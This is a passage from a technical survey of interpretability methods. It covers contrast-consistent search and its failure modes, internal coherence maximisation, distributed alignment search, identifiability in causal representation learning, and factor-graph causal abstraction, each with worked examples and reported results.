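### Other features that satisfy the same relations

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two relations don't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for *x*⁺ and 0 for *x*⁻ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. Ten questions allow 1,024 such labellings, all with zero loss, but only one gives the true answers and only one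 gives their exact opposites.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for imperfect probes. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 on some question, replacing these values with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer and leaves the consistency term at 0.01. But the original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only outputs near 0. They corrected this with a symmetric version that also rewards outputs near 1. With that version, the swap doesn't change the loss, so one can turn any probe into one that gives arbitrary answers and has the same loss.

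The proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can't track the number of letters in a question unless the activations make that property available, and Farquhar and colleagues say that training may not find these probes. Which probe training finds depends on which properties are prominent in the activations, so they ran experiments to test whether truth is the most prominent.

In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each text. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and a clustering method separated the reviews by the added word instead. The 50 CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and a substantial number of them matched the added word 100%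 of the time.

The word is the same in both texts of a pair, so a probe that read only the word would give both texts the same probability and do badly on consistency. To score well, a probe has to respond to the combination of word and answer, for example by giving high values to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about a more realistic experiment, in which a character called Alice gives her opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review, but they may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer.

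That explanation doesn't fit their experiment on text topics. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who never admits that a text is about a company, and she had not yet given an opinion on the text. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the correct topic. The effect also varied between models. In one trained to follow instructions, the explicit opinion had little effect until Alice had repeated it several times.

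Farquhar and colleagues disagree with a reply from Burns, who expected a model to contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which Hänni co-wrote, keeps the relations but groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately, so that a distraction like "Banana" has less influence on the result.

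Another option is to add relations. Hänni suggests requiring consistency under all the rules of logic, not just negation. This would rule out the even-letters property, because the truth of "A and B" must follow from the truth of A and of B. But logic doesn't determine whether the basic statements are true, so *n* independent basic statements leave 2ⁿ possible assignments of truth values, including the beliefs of any consistent character. Hänni notes that one could also add a few labelled facts, such as "2 + 2 = 4", which would move the method partway back towards supervision.

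Extra relations are also risky because the model may not obey them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested whether the probability a language model gives agrees with the average of the probabilities it gives after receiving more information, as probability theory requires. On most datasets, the models were much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. The test examined the models' answers, not their activations, but it still weakens the case for assuming that a model's internal beliefs are coherent.

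### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced most of the handwritten relations with the model's own sense of which labels belong together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches over sets of labels and not over directions in activation space. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others:

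$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big)-(\text{number of contradictions})$$

One of their illustrations has four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. In each pair, one statement must be true and the other false, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. Of these four, the model predicts the labels best when they all follow one idea, that honesty and correct code are more harmless.

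The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. The table gives percentage accuracies for Llama models with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and 70 billion on the other tasks.

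| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematical solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the better assistant reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

In the last row, each given label came from a single crowdworker. The comparison with CCS isn't entirely fair, because CCS trains only a linear probe while ICM updates the whole model. Still, ICM came close to supervised training on two tasks and exceeded it on the third.

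The handwritten relations contributed less than the predictions. On the misconceptions task, removing the penalty for contradictions made the results only moderately worse. On the assistant replies, the search without it almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reading in which maximising this kind of coherence means choosing the behaviour with the shortest description under the pretrained model. This is close to Hänni's bet, with the network itself used to measure how natural a concept is.

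ICM can therefore only find concepts that already come naturally to the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They instructed the model only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the opposite case, in which some unwanted concept comes more naturally than truth. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also tested CCS, PCA and several others. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less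 than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly all methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when prompted for factual correctness.

They also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method should give clear scores to the mathematics problems and middling scores to the value judgements, but every method's scores were about as confident on both. In practice, nobody would have the labels needed to notice such failures.

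Even without distractions, the method has limits. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning pulled ahead when the training set grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples. They think larger training runs teach a model something new, while unsupervised methods only bring out what it has already learned.

### Utility as a hard case

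Hänni's post also contains an example in which the relations fail even in principle. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms state what consistent preferences between gambles look like: for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Preferences that satisfy the axioms amount to ranking gambles by the expected value of some utility function *u*. One could therefore search a model for a quantity that obeys

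$$u\big(\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B\big)=\alpha\,u(A)+(1-\alpha)\,u(B)$$

where the left side refers to a gamble that yields A with probability α and B otherwise.

Hänni points out that the expectation of any random variable satisfies these relations. Suppose each prize is scored by the number of letters in its name, and each gamble by its expected score. An apple scores 5, a pear scores 4, and an even chance of either scores 4.5. Ranking gambles by this score satisfies every axiom, even though the ranking isn't a preference. Adding more gambles to the search doesn't rule out such rankings, because the relations hold for every assignment of values to prizes. Hänni suggests fine-tuning or prompting the model so that its preferences become more prominent.

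Preferences affect what an agent chooses in a way that letter counts don't. The axioms relate utilities only to one another, and the CCS loss contains only probe outputs, so neither rules out a quantity that the rest of the network doesn't use.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) adds the missing connection to the network's behaviour. It fixes a complete algorithm as the regularities and uses interchange interventions to score candidate features. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduces DAS with a network small enough to check by hand.

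The network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It first rotates the inputs by 20 degrees and then tests whether the sum of the results exceeds 1.8:

$$h_1=x_1\cos20^\circ-x_2\sin20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin20^\circ+x_2\cos20^\circ,\qquad O=h_1+h_2-1.8$$

The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines the two. If we run it on (0, 1) but replace its first variable with the value from a run on (1, 1), its output changes from false to true. If *h*₁ held the first variable, replacing *h*₁ in the same way would have the same effect on the network. But *h*₁ is 0.60 on (1, 1) and *h*₂ is 0.94 on (0, 1), so the network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means false.

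Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal the inputs exactly. Swapping the first of these coordinates turns the state for (0, 1) into the state for (1, 1). The output is then 0.08, which means true, as the algorithm predicts. Testing one neuron at a time had made this correct algorithm look wrong.

In larger networks nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. For a rotation **R** and a matrix **P** that keeps only the coordinates assigned to one variable, the swap is

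$$h' = \mathbf{R}^{-1}\big[(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})\,\mathbf{R}\,h_{\text{base}}+\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{R}\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The network runs on a base input with *h*′ in place of its usual state, and the loss measures how far its output is from the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Gradient descent changes only **R**, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

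The main experiment used networks trained on hierarchical equality, the two-pair matching task from the earlier example with shapes. In the first layer, the best DAS result was an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00, for the algorithm that computes whether each pair matches. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. These figures come from the data used to train the rotation, and the DAS results are the best of three runs, so they somewhat favour the method.

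Of two other algorithms for the same task, the one that stores only whether the left pair matches reached 0.99, while the one that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 0.5 in the first layer. DAS can therefore rule out a wrong algorithm even when that algorithm solves the task perfectly.

Coordinates with a perfect IIA for a variable may store the inputs to that variable rather than the variable itself. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a set of coordinates with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word implies the other. A further search split the same coordinates into parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network had apparently stored both words there without yet computing how they relate. A similar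 attempt to split the "left pair matches" variable did no better than chance, so in that case the network did seem to store the relation itself.

The search can also succeed when it shouldn't. In experiments on untrained networks with random weights, DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large space contains many random effects to exploit. Nonlinear maps give the search even more freedom. Swaps within a learned subspace can also sometimes change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

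### Letting the relations vary

The simplest way to let the relations vary is to run DAS once for each candidate algorithm and keep the best, as the comparison between the three hierarchical-equality algorithms does on a very small scale. But the number of candidates grows quickly. There were only three algorithms for adding three numbers two at a time, but there are 15 for four numbers and more than 34 million for ten, and each one would need its own rotation. A joint method therefore has to search the algorithms as efficiently as gradient descent searches the rotations.

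The loss also has to compare different algorithms fairly. With a fixed algorithm, every rotation is evaluated on the same test, but a search that can change the algorithm can improve its score by choosing one that is easier to match. For example, an algorithm with no intermediate variables matches any network that gets the answers right, because it predicts nothing about the network's internals. The algorithm that stores only the left comparison scores 0.99, almost as high as the fuller one's 1.00, although it accounts for less of the computation. The loss therefore has to count the interventions that an algorithm doesn't cover, as well as those it gets wrong.

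The same thing happens with contrast pairs. CCS requires the two probabilities in a pair to add up to 1, so the feature has to change with the answer. If the search could also choose the relation *p*(*x*⁺) = *p*(*x*⁻), with the symmetric confidence term, any clear-cut property of the question itself would score perfectly, such as its topic, its length or whether it contains the word "Banana". The relation would hold even though the feature had nothing to do with whether the answer was true. Fixed relations also specify which concept the researcher is looking for. If they can vary, the researcher has to work out afterwards what the search has found.

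Searching for the regularities along with the features can correct a mistaken assumption about those regularities. If a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation consistently added up to 0.9, a joint method could learn that relation, whereas CCS, which assumes they add up to 1, would treat every pair as an error. To learn such relations without accepting trivial ones, the method needs other constraints, such as data showing how the features behave under several different interventions.

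## Learning causal variables and the graph that links them at once

Researchers in causal representation learning study which constraints are enough to rule out trivial relations. They assume that hidden variables affect one another and that an unknown function mixes them into the observed data. They try to recover the variables together with their causal graph, which records which variable directly affects which. For a neural network, the observed data are the activations, the hidden variables are the features, and the graph and its rules are the regularities.

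### Identifiability

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, define when such a problem has a unique answer. Let θ be a complete hypothesis, consisting of the mixing function, the causal graph and the rules by which the variables change. Each θ implies a probability distribution *P*_θ over the observations. The model is identifiable if any two hypotheses that imply the same distribution are equivalent:

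$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \sim \theta'$$

Requiring the two hypotheses to be strictly equal would be too much, because one can always renumber the hidden variables or change their units and adjust the mixing function to match. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore count hypotheses that differ only in these ways as equivalent. They also define a weaker property, linear identifiability, which fixes the variables only up to weighted sums. If the true variables are *a* and *b*, a method with only this weaker guarantee might return *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and would not determine which of the two descriptions of the product *ab* is right.

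An identifiability theorem shows whether the data determine the answer. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so a training run may still fail to find that answer.

### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis relies on linear mixing. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, independence no longer determines the variables. Lachapelle and colleagues attribute this result to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen.

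Suppose two independent variables are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We stretch each one so that it follows a standard Gaussian distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and then undo the stretching. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), then (0.76, 0.76). Rotating independent Gaussian variables of equal variance leaves them independent, so the new pair is also independent and evenly spread, but each new variable depends on both of the old ones. A mixing function that reverses these steps and then applies the original mixing function produces exactly the same observations from the new pair. Any other angle works too, so no amount of data can single out the original pair.

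In the linear case, non-Gaussian distributions prevent this, because rotating independent non-Gaussian variables generally makes them dependent. A nonlinear function removes this obstacle by turning the variables into Gaussians before the rotation.

Interventions can help distinguish the original variables from the rotated pair. Suppose an experimenter doubles the standard deviation of the first Gaussian variable, raising its variance from 1 to 4, and leaves the second unchanged. The original variables remain independent, but the rotated pair now has a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A researcher who requires independence under both conditions can therefore reject the rotated pair. Lachapelle and colleagues cite more general theorems, under which the hidden variables can be recovered if they are independent given another observed quantity and that quantity affects them strongly enough. The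 quantity can be an action, the environment the data came from, the time, or an earlier observation.

### Sparse mechanisms

Lachapelle and colleagues add another source of information, the sparsity of the causal graph. They learn the variables and the graph together instead of recovering the variables first, and they prove that a preference for few links can itself determine the variables.

The example is a series of images showing a tree, a robot and a ball, along with the commands someone sends to the robot. The hidden variables are the horizontal positions *T*, *R* and *B*. Each position depends on its own previous value. The robot may also hit the tree, and the ball may bounce off either of them. That makes six links between successive time steps, plus one from the command to the robot.

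Now suppose a method returns (*T* + *R*)/√2 and (*R* − *T*)/√2 instead of *T* and *R*. If every position receives independent Gaussian noise of the same size, the noise in the two new variables is independent as well, so independence doesn't rule them out. But the number of links goes up:

| Variable | Causes, with the true positions | Causes, with the mixed positions |
|---|---|---|
| First | *T* | both mixed variables |
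| Second | *T*, *R*, command | both mixed variables, command |
| Ball | *T*, *R*, *B* | both mixed variables, *B* |
| Command also affects the first variable | no | yes |
| Total links | 7 | 9 |

A penalty on links therefore favours the true positions. The comparison could fail if some effects happened to cancel in the mixed description, so the theorem assumes that the effects vary enough between situations to rule this out.

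It also requires that the learned model reproduce the data distribution exactly, that its graph have no more links than the true one, and that the true graph meet a condition on its shape. For every variable, there must be sets of causes and effects whose only common member is that variable. The tree meets this condition because only the tree affects the tree's position, and the ball meets it because the ball affects only itself. The robot meets it because the robot is the only variable that both affects the robot and is affected by it. The condition always holds if each variable affects its own next value and no two variables affect each other. Under all these assumptions, the variables and the graph are unique up to order and units.

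Commands can also distinguish the variables, even without any dependence on time. If one command affects variables 1 and 2, another affects 1 and 3, and a third affects 2 and 3, each variable is the only one that two of the commands share. The method also learns which variables each command affects, so the experimenter doesn't need to know this beforehand, and interventions with unknown targets are a special case.

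In simulations, Lachapelle and colleagues passed 10 hidden variables through a random neural network to produce 20 observed ones. They trained a model to reconstruct the observations and predict how the hidden variables change, with a penalty on the number of links. They scored the result with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the absolute correlations. Most of the methods they compared had a low MCC even though weighted sums of their learned variables predicted the true ones well, which shows that they had found the right space without separating the individual variables. The new method did considerably better when the penalty's strength was suitable, but too strong a penalty removed real links.

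The penalty usually still helped, though less, when the data violated one of the theorem's conditions. It didn't help when the variables' dependence on the past varied too little. These tests support the theorem on data built to resemble its assumptions. The theorem allows no more hidden variables than observed dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with superposition.

### Relations between features in a language model

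Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, applied this approach to language-model activations. Their model resembles an SAE in that activations are a linear mixture of features, but it also learns how the features depend on one another. If *z*ₜ is the list of features at token *t*, then

$$z_t=\sum_{\tau} B_\tau z_{t-\tau}+M z_t+\varepsilon_t$$

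The matrices *B*_τ describe effects from features τ tokens earlier, *M* describes relations among features at the same token, and ε is the unexplained remainder. For example, if the entry of *B*₁ linking the first feature to the second is 0.8, a value of 2 in the first feature adds 1.6 to the second at the next token.

Training minimises three quantities together: the reconstruction error, the absolute size of ε, and the absolute size of the entries in *B* and *M*. The penalty on ε corresponds to assuming that ε follows a Laplace distribution. Song and colleagues chose this distribution over the Gaussian used in earlier work because independent Gaussian noise looks the same after a rotation, as in the example above.

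The proof adapts an earlier theorem for the nonlinear case and requires smooth distributions, enough variation over time, and a sparse graph in which no neighbour of a variable is linked to all of that variable's other neighbours. The features are then unique up to order and scale. Recovering the direction of the links also requires that any two features linked at the same token have different causes at earlier tokens.

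The linear form also makes the method practical in higher dimensions. On artificial data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the MCC stayed at about 0.9. Of two nonlinear methods, one ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and the other didn't scale beyond 16.

Song and colleagues took real activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, using 50 million tokens of text and time lags of up to 20 tokens. Their features did about as well as ordinary SAE features on standard SAE benchmarks. To test the relations, they chose types of text with an obvious pattern, such as court rulings that mention "APPEALS" early and "AFFIRMED" at the end. They took the strongest relation between two features that were active in this text but not in contrasting text, and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all coefficients. For comparison, they trained an SAE first and then fitted a regression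 between its features.

| Text | SAE, then regression | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The joint model scores much higher, but the scoring method is biased towards it. Its training pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks their standard deviation and so inflates the score of any coefficient that stays large. In a matrix with 99 zeros and a single 1, the 1 scores about 10 even if it is meaningless. A regression with the same penalty would be a fairer baseline.

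Many of the listed relations are easy to interpret. Features for nationalities predict features for the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. Features for formal vocabulary, such as "senate", predict features for formal verbs, such as "deny" (0.99). At a single token, a feature for months is linked to one for full dates, but the coefficient is only 0.02. The guarantee fits the version with 768 features, the same as the number of activation dimensions, but most of the published examples come from a version with 3,072 features.

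The coefficients describe which features at a layer tend to follow which, a pattern that the text and the lower layers could produce by themselves. They can't be the causal effects of interventions on the network at that layer, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones only into higher layers. If a researcher overwrote the "appeals" feature at one layer while keeping the text the same, the "affirmed" feature at a later token of that layer would not change.

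### Different algorithms for different inputs

Researchers can use interchange interventions to connect the variables to the network's behaviour. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses them to search for which algorithm applies to which inputs. The search is only partly joint, because people still propose the algorithms.

The test case is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Distributed alignment search tested each layer for various intermediate results. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only their total. Between those layers, no informative hypothesis correctly predicted the result of every swap. An IIA of, say, 70% is hard to interpret because the hypothesis might be right for most inputs or misleading for all of them.

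The researchers therefore combined hypotheses. A combined model might add *x* and *y* first for some inputs, add *y* and *z* first for others, and leave the order unspecified for the rest. They measured a combination's strength as the share of inputs for which it specifies intermediate steps. A hypothesis with no intermediate steps has a strength of zero, even though its IIA is perfect.

To assign the inputs, the procedure tests swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible sums, separately for each hypothesis. For each pair, neither, one or both of the two possible swaps can succeed. The procedure ranks inputs by how well their swaps work and adds them to a group until the next one would bring the group's average IIA below a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group found under any hypothesis, removes those inputs, and repeats with the rest.

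At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but the difference disappeared at 80%. In a second task with 64 logical expressions, single hypotheses covered at most half the inputs with perfect IIA, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

The procedure groups inputs because swaps among them succeeded, so a high IIA within a group partly reflects that selection. It also gives no general rule for which inputs belong to which group. A rule such as "the network adds *x* and *y* first whenever *x* is small" would be a further regularity, which someone could test on new inputs. The features don't depend on the grouping, because the researchers learned each alignment separately and kept it fixed.

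### Factor graphs

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) removes the need to propose an algorithm. It assumes that neurons affect one another through a smaller number of hidden variables, or factors. Several earlier neurons determine each factor, which then affects several later neurons. This forms a factor graph, in which every link runs from a neuron to a factor or from a factor to a neuron.

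Suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed factor *Z*₁, which drives neurons 4 and 5. Neurons 2 and 3 feed factor *Z*₂, which drives neurons 5 and 6. If we hide the factors and record only which early neuron affects which later one, we get this table, where 1 means that there is an effect:

| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

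The full table for all six neurons, called *A*, has zeros everywhere else. Let *Q* record which neurons feed which factors, and *R* which neurons the factors drive. Then

$$A=Q\diamond R^{\top},\qquad A_{ij}=1 \text{ exactly when } Q_{ik}=R_{jk}=1 \text{ for some factor } k$$

The symbol ◇ stands for a Boolean product, in which an entry is 1 if at least one route connects the two neurons. For example, neuron 2 reaches neuron 5 through both factors, but the entry is 1, not 2.

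To recover the factors, we look for minimal rows, meaning nonzero rows that don't contain a smaller nonzero row. Rows 1 and 3 are minimal, but row 2 isn't because it contains row 1. Row 1 shows that one factor drives neurons 4 and 5, and row 3 shows that another drives 5 and 6. Columns 4 and 6 are also minimal. Column 4 shows that neurons 1 and 2 feed one factor, and column 6 shows that 2 and 3 feed another. Neuron 1 affects neuron 4 but not neuron 6, so row 1 and column 4 belong to the same factor. Row 3 and column 6 belong to the other, which recovers the original graph.

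This works because neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6 are anchors. Neuron 1 is an in-anchor because it feeds only *Z*₁, and neuron 4 is an out-anchor because it depends only on *Z*₁. Neurons 3 and 6 are the in-anchor and out-anchor for *Z*₂, respectively. Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has at least one anchor of each kind.

Without anchors, the answer may not be unique. Suppose neuron 1 affects neurons 5 and 6, neuron 2 affects 4 and 6, and neuron 3 affects 4 and 5. One factor for each early neuron would explain these effects, and so would one factor for each later neuron. Both explanations use three factors and reproduce the table exactly.

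In 2024 Zhu and colleagues also tried to find an abstraction without knowing its variables. According to Saulus and colleagues, the 2024 method requires linear models, linear translations between the two levels, and interventions that shift a variable by a given amount. Each neuron can belong to only one factor, which excludes the example above, where neuron 2 feeds two factors. The anchor assumption is weaker because it allows most neurons to take part in several factors, as long as each factor has some neurons of its own.

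### What the theorems guarantee

Saulus and colleagues prove four main results. The first is that if a factor graph generates the neurons' values, the model over the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the model over the neurons alone. The proof assumes that earlier neurons completely determine each factor. Under this assumption, the result holds for every distribution of inputs and for interventions that set neurons to constants.

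For example, let *Z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *Z*₂ = *x*₂ + *x*₃. Let neuron 4 equal 2*Z*₁, let neuron 6 equal *Z*₂, and let a third factor, *Z*₃, be the sum of the two neurons. The rule in the model over factors is then *Z*₃ = 2*Z*₁ + *Z*₂. If the first three neurons all equal 1, *Z*₃ is 6. Setting neuron 4 to 10 raises *Z*₃ to 12. In the model over factors, this intervention changes the rule to *Z*₃ = 10 + *Z*₂, which also gives 12. An intervention on a neuron can thus change part of a factor's rule without fixing the factor's value.

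The second theorem shows that *A* uniquely determines *Q* and *R*, up to the numbering of the factors, if every factor has both kinds of anchor. It covers only factor graphs of this kind, and a network can still have several perfect abstractions of other forms.

Knowing the graph doesn't determine the factors' values. In the example, replacing *Z*₁ with its cube and having neuron 4 take the cube root before doubling it would leave every neuron's value unchanged. By the third theorem, if every factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, plus a constant, its values are determined except for their scale and offset. Saulus and colleagues prove a similar result for neurons that depend linearly on the factors. If both dependencies are nonlinear, any reversible relabelling of the values remains possible.

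Their fourth result is that if the learned functions don't change too steeply, the average error of the abstraction is at most a constant plus a multiple of the training loss. Better predictions of the neurons therefore lower this bound. But the multiple grows with the steepness of the functions and can grow with the number of factors in a chain, so the bound may be loose in a deep network.

### Searching for factors

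The search adapts a method by Lopez and colleagues for learning causal graphs over observed variables. It chooses a graph Φ and functions Θ to solve

$$\max_{\Phi,\Theta} S(\Phi,\Theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^{\mathrm{DAG}}=0,\;\; C^{\mathrm{anchors}}=0,\;\; C^{\mathrm{sparsity}}\le \mathrm{tol}$$

*S* measures how well the factors predict the neurons, both in normal runs and under interventions, excluding neurons that an intervention sets directly. The first constraint rules out loops. In a layered network, this means every neuron that feeds a factor must lie in an earlier layer than every neuron the factor drives. The second constraint requires anchors, and the third allows only a limited share of the possible links between neurons and factors (20% in the experiments). This joint search follows the general formula given earlier, but with hard limits instead of weighted penalties.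 The researcher must choose the number of factors, and the theory assumes that this number is correct.

Saulus and colleagues tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 observed variables and 3 to 8 factors. They generated five graphs for each setting, rejecting any that lacked anchors. For each graph, they trained dozens of models and, among those that met the constraints, kept the one that best predicted the validation data. In the 13 settings where at least one of the two steps was linear, the MCC averaged 0.83.

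The scale of this measure is misleading, because a mixture of the right factors also scores well. To provide a comparison, they applied random rotations to the true factors and to the learned ones. These results are for nonlinear steps into the factors and linear steps out of them:

| Variables and factors | Layers | Noise | Learned | True factors rotated | Learned factors rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
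| 16 and 3 | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 64 and 6 | yes | no | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 16 and 3 | no | no | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 64 and 6 | no | no | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 16 and 3 | no | yes | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 64 and 6 | no | yes | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

In the second row, the method clearly finds individual factors. In the third, its advantage is small compared with the variation between graphs (standard deviation 0.13). In the simplest fully linear settings, with 16 variables, the MCC was only 0.87 or 0.88, even though weighted sums of the learned factors predicted the true ones perfectly. The method had therefore found the right space but still mixed some of the factors.

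When both steps were nonlinear, the MCC fell to 0.63. Saulus and colleagues expected a drop, since ordinary correlation penalises the relabelling that the theory allows. A measure that also detects curved relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. But other measures that should also tolerate relabelling stayed lower, and Saulus and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

In a linear setting with 64 variables, including interventions in the training data did not improve the result. The MCC was 0.81 with interventions and 0.83 with normal runs alone. The assumed structure seems to account for most of that performance.

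### Divisibility by six

Saulus and colleagues also tried the method on five small networks they had trained to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and reached almost perfect accuracy. An obvious algorithm for this task checks whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3.

They recorded the 96 hidden neurons in 200,000 normal runs. They also set each neuron in turn to values it had taken on other inputs, which produced another 48,000 examples. After training a model with three factors, they compared the factors with concepts from the obvious algorithm and with divisibility by 5, 7 and 11, which are irrelevant to the task. On the measure that detects curved relationships, the relevant concepts averaged 0.72 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. With ordinary correlation, the averages were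 0.41 and 0.03. The results for individual concepts differ widely:

| Concept | Best ordinary correlation | Best score including curved relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Beating the controls doesn't show that the method found any intermediate step, because a factor that held only the network's final answer would beat them too. Its correlation would be about 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3, but almost zero with the controls. The correlation of 0.80 for divisibility by 2 is stronger evidence, because it is well above the 0.45 that the answer alone would produce. There is no comparable evidence for divisibility by 3, and the correlation for the sum of the digits is barely higher than for divisibility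 by 5.

Saulus and colleagues point out that the networks may use another algorithm. In that case, low scores would count against the obvious algorithm and not against the method. Interventions on the learned factors could help decide between these explanations by showing whether the factors control the output as the learned model predicts. Saulus and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

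### Anchors in large networks

The anchor assumption matters most for larger networks. Saulus and colleagues defend it by analogy with genes that mark a single cell type and with specialised brain regions. They expect some neurons in a large network to contribute to only one concept, even if most contribute to many. The divisibility experiment can't confirm this, because the search requires every learned factor to have anchors whether or not the network's own graph has them.

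In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so it is unclear which graph the assumption should apply to. Taken literally, the wiring of the divisibility networks needs only two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers. Every neuron is then an anchor, but each factor stands for a whole layer and explains nothing. The limit on links rules out this solution, which would use 128 of the 192 possible links, or 67%. With three factors and a limit of 20%, the learned graph can contain at most 57 of 288 links, so it leaves out connections that exist in the network, although the uniqueness theorem assumes that the graph is exact.

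Superposition creates a more basic conflict, because each factor needs its own in-anchor and so there can't be more factors than neurons. If a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, the features can't all be factors with anchors. Features can also lack anchors when they don't outnumber the neurons. In the small network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, both hidden neurons depend on both inputs, so neither input has an out-anchor.

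Anchors also become rare as the number of factors grows, unless the links become sparser. Suppose each neuron feeds each factor with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *n* neurons and *m* factors, the expected number of in-anchors per factor is

$$n\,p\,(1-p)^{m-1}$$

With 64 neurons, 6 factors and *p* = 0.1, the expected number of anchors per factor is about 3.8. With 10,000 neurons, 100 factors and the same *p*, it falls to 0.03, so hardly any factor would have an anchor. Lowering *p* to 0.01 raises it to 37. Real links aren't random, so these figures only illustrate the trend, but they suggest that anchors are plausible in large networks only if each neuron is linked to very few factors.

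Saulus and colleagues suspect that a weaker condition would be enough, namely that each factor differs from any small group of others by at least one neuron. They haven't proved a full uniqueness theorem for it. One could also run the search on variables other than neurons, such as SAE entries, whose links may be sparser. The factors would then depend on how well those entries were chosen.

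## Training features for sparse connections between them

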